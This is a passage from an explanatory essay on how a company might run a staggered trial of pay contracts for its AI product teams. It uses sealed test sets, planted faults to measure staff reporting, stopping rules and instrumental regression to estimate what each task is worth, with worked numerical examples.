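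The company should compare teams with each other in the same month, because all the products may improve over time for other reasons, such as a better model. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a "vertical" comparison and notes that it preserves the benefit of randomisation.

The months around a switch need separate treatment, because a team that knows its suite bonus is about to end may rush to finish fixes, and a search begun under the old contract may produce a finding under the new one. The company can exclude the month before and the month after each switch from the analysis. It should also switch whole teams, since people may react badly if a teammate has a different contract.

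Delaying a change for some groups is hard to justify if nobody doubts that it helps. The company therefore introduces the reporting rules everywhere on the first day and staggers only the pay changes, whose effect is uncertain.

These trials can also fail for practical reasons. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a trial of a hospital programme to prevent delirium in older patients. Results varied widely between groups, too few patients enrolled and the data were of limited quality, so the researchers couldn't draw valid conclusions about whether it worked. The company should collect data for a few months before the first team switches, to find out whether its records are complete.

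### Outcomes that don't affect pay

Every quarter, outside experts search each product for failures and score it on those its team missed. The score doesn't affect anyone's pay, and the experts don't know which contract the team is on.

The company also rotates the test suite. Each quarter, staff from other teams write 400 new tests. The company adds a random half to the suite, keeps the other half sealed until the end of the quarter, and retires the oldest tests. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally difficult. If the product passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 85 percent of the sealed ones, the team has probably made fixes that work only for the prompts it saw. With 200 independent tests in each half, luck would rarely produce a gap that large.

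### Checking reports with planted faults

To interpret a fall in recorded failures, the company has to know whether people still report them. OSHA's memo recommends measuring willingness to report but doesn't say how. One way is to plant known faults in the product's test copies, which customers never use, and count how many the staff report. Someone outside the team keeps a list of the planted faults and leaves them out of the count of recorded failures.

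Suppose a team records 60 real failures in the quarter before its panel bonus starts and 45 in a later quarter. In each quarter the company plants 40 faults. The team reports 30 of them (75 percent) the first time and 20 (50 percent) the second. The estimate of the true number of failures is:

**true failures = recorded failures / share of planted faults reported**

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
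| Recorded failures | 60 | 45 |
| Share of planted faults reported | 75% | 50% |
| Estimated true failures | 80 | 90 |

The record improved by a quarter, but the estimated number of failures rose by an eighth. Perhaps people feared the panel would hold failures against them despite the rule.

The calculation assumes that staff are equally likely to find and report planted and real faults. If planted faults are easier to find, both estimates are too low. For example, if staff are half as likely to report a real fault as a planted one in both quarters, the true numbers are 160 and 180, and the proportional rise is the same. A change in the difficulty of the planted faults between quarters is more serious, because it can make a fall look like a rise. If the second set was harder to find, and staff still reported 75 percent of the real faults, the true number fell to 60. The company should therefore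 write all 80 planted faults in advance and divide them between the quarters at random. It also has to make them realistic, because staff who learn to recognise planted faults can report those and keep quiet about the rest.

The estimates are also subject to chance. With these numbers, the underlying failure rate could plausibly have done anything from falling by a third to nearly doubling. The fall in reporting is more certain, since a difference as large as 30 out of 40 versus 20 out of 40 would be unusual if willingness to report hadn't changed. The company can't tell whether the product became safer or more dangerous, so it can't treat the drop from 60 to 45 as an improvement.

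When a fault goes unreported, employees may have missed it or concealed it. To tell which, the company can plant some faults directly in an employee's review queue and check whether she opened them. It should never pay people for reporting planted faults, because they would then hunt for those instead of real ones.

### When to stop the trial

Managers who have argued for a new contract may find reasons to continue it when early results are bad. The company should decide beforehand which results would make it stop the rollout. For example, it could pause the rollout if any team reports 24 or fewer of its 40 planted faults. A team whose true reporting rate is still 75 percent would trigger this rule in about 3 percent of checks, while a team whose rate has fallen to 50 percent would trigger it in 92 percent.

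The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks, and is about 15 percent over six checks of one team if nothing has changed. If a check fails, the company could pause further switches and repeat the check with another 40 faults before ending the trial. One serious product failure should prompt an investigation but shouldn't end the trial automatically, since such failures are rare and depend heavily on luck.

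A pause must not cost the staff money, because they would then have a reason to hide the problems that the trial is supposed to detect. The company therefore pays any bonus already earned and replaces the rest with the flat payment.

### Learning what each task is worth

The rollout can also improve on the experts' guesses about the value of searching. Comparing teams that search a lot with teams that search little isn't enough, because the record of how much each team searches is noisy. In the simplest case, if half the variation in that record is noise, an ordinary regression (a statistical fit of one quantity to another) will estimate the value of searching at half its true level.

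The method in Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, avoids this problem by using differences between contracts. A contract changes what people do, but it has no connection with the noise in the records. Let β be the pay rates for each task, x the recorded effort, y the benefit to the company and θ the true value of each task. On average, x equals actual effort and y equals θ times that effort, so whatever remains of y after subtracting θ·x is noise that has nothing to do with β:

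E[β(y − θ·x)] = 0

Solving this for θ gives the estimate:

**θ̂ = (BᵀX)⁻¹BᵀY**

B, X and Y contain the pay rates, recorded efforts and benefits, respectively, from every period. This technique is called instrumental regression, and the contract is the instrument.

The method is easier to follow with two changes in pay. Suppose ending the suite bonus reduces fixes by 10 units, raises searching by 4 and lowers the benefit by 2. The panel bonus then reduces fixes by 1, raises searching by 5 and raises the benefit by 9. The two results give two equations:

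−10θ₁ + 4θ₂ = −2

−θ₁ + 5θ₂ = 9

The solution is θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2, so searching is worth twice as much as suite work.

The estimate requires an unbiased record of every task, and the company has none for searching. It could hire experts to grade a sample of searches, at considerable cost. But it can learn from the first change without measuring searching, as long as it has a reliable measure of the overall benefit, such as the outside experts' score. The company lost 10 fixes and only 2 units of benefit, so each fix was worth a net 0.2 after allowing for the searching it displaced. That net value is the numerator of the earlier bonus formula, so a small suite bonus might be worthwhile.

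Zuo also derives the best contract from θ. Suppose that doubling every kind of effort multiplies its cost by 2ᵏ. An agent who is indifferent to risk works until β equals the marginal cost of each task, so the employer pays β·a for effort a, which comes to k times the total cost of that effort. The employer's profit, θ·a − kc(a), is highest when θ is k times the marginal cost. The best pay rates are therefore:

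β = θ/k

With the quadratic costs used in earlier examples, k is 2 and the employer pays half of each task's value. The company shouldn't adopt this rule. In Zuo's model, people do nothing without a bonus, and the employer can't offset generous bonuses with a lower salary. The company's safety teams already search willingly, so it can use the method to estimate θ but not to set pay.

### What a small company cannot learn

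Six teams provide 24 team-quarters of data a year. Suppose the benefit score typically varies by 10 points from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to pay. Even if half the team-quarters fall under each contract, an estimate of the effect of ending the suite bonus from one year's data will have a margin of error of about 8 points. The true effect in the example was a loss of 2 points. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the company would need 64 years of data.

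Even a much larger organisation can struggle to tell whether a change to its bonuses worked. In the car manufacturer's trial, Pierce and colleagues had 294 dealerships and still couldn't rule out that paying bonuses in advance made no difference (p = 0.086). With only six dealerships, their standard error would have been about seven times as large, or 9.4 cars a month, compared with a typical dealership's monthly sales of about 51.

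Theoretical results also call for large samples. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proved how many workers an employer must study to find a linear contract whose profit is within ε of the best possible one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number grows in proportion to:

ln(1/δ)/ε²

Here ε is a fraction of the largest possible reward. For 95 percent confidence, the expression is about 300 when ε is 10 percent and 1,200 when it is 5 percent. The proof multiplies a similar expression by 6,912, though Høgsgaard did not try to keep that constant small. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate of growth. The result also assumes that the employer can calculate how profitable the sampled workers would be under any linear contract, which is far more than an employer would learn from a pilot.

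A test that covers several tasks needs more contracts as well as more people. Georgiadis and Powell show that when a job has one task, comparing the existing contract with one alternative can be enough to find the best small improvement. In data from two experiments, contracts based on a single comparison achieved about 68 and 75 percent of the gain possible with full knowledge. With M tasks, the employer needs at least (M + 1)/2 alternatives, rounded up, because it also has to learn how each task affects the others. For the four tasks here, that means three new contracts plus the existing one, so most of the contracts would have at most two teams each. The theory also assumes that the employer has unlimited data on each contract.

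A small company can improve its chances by testing contracts that differ a lot. If it doubles the difference in the suite bonus and the teams respond in proportion, it needs only a quarter of the data. But a larger bonus harms searching more during the trial, and the trial would still take 16 years, which is too long to wait.

The company's trial is better suited to detecting serious harm than to fine-tuning pay. The company can plant 40 faults or seal 200 tests every quarter, so it can learn fairly quickly whether people have stopped reporting faults or started training on the test suite. To estimate the value of searching, it will have to rely mainly on its experts or pool results with other companies that score their products in the same way. In the example, 32 similar companies pooling their results could reach the 1-point margin in two years.
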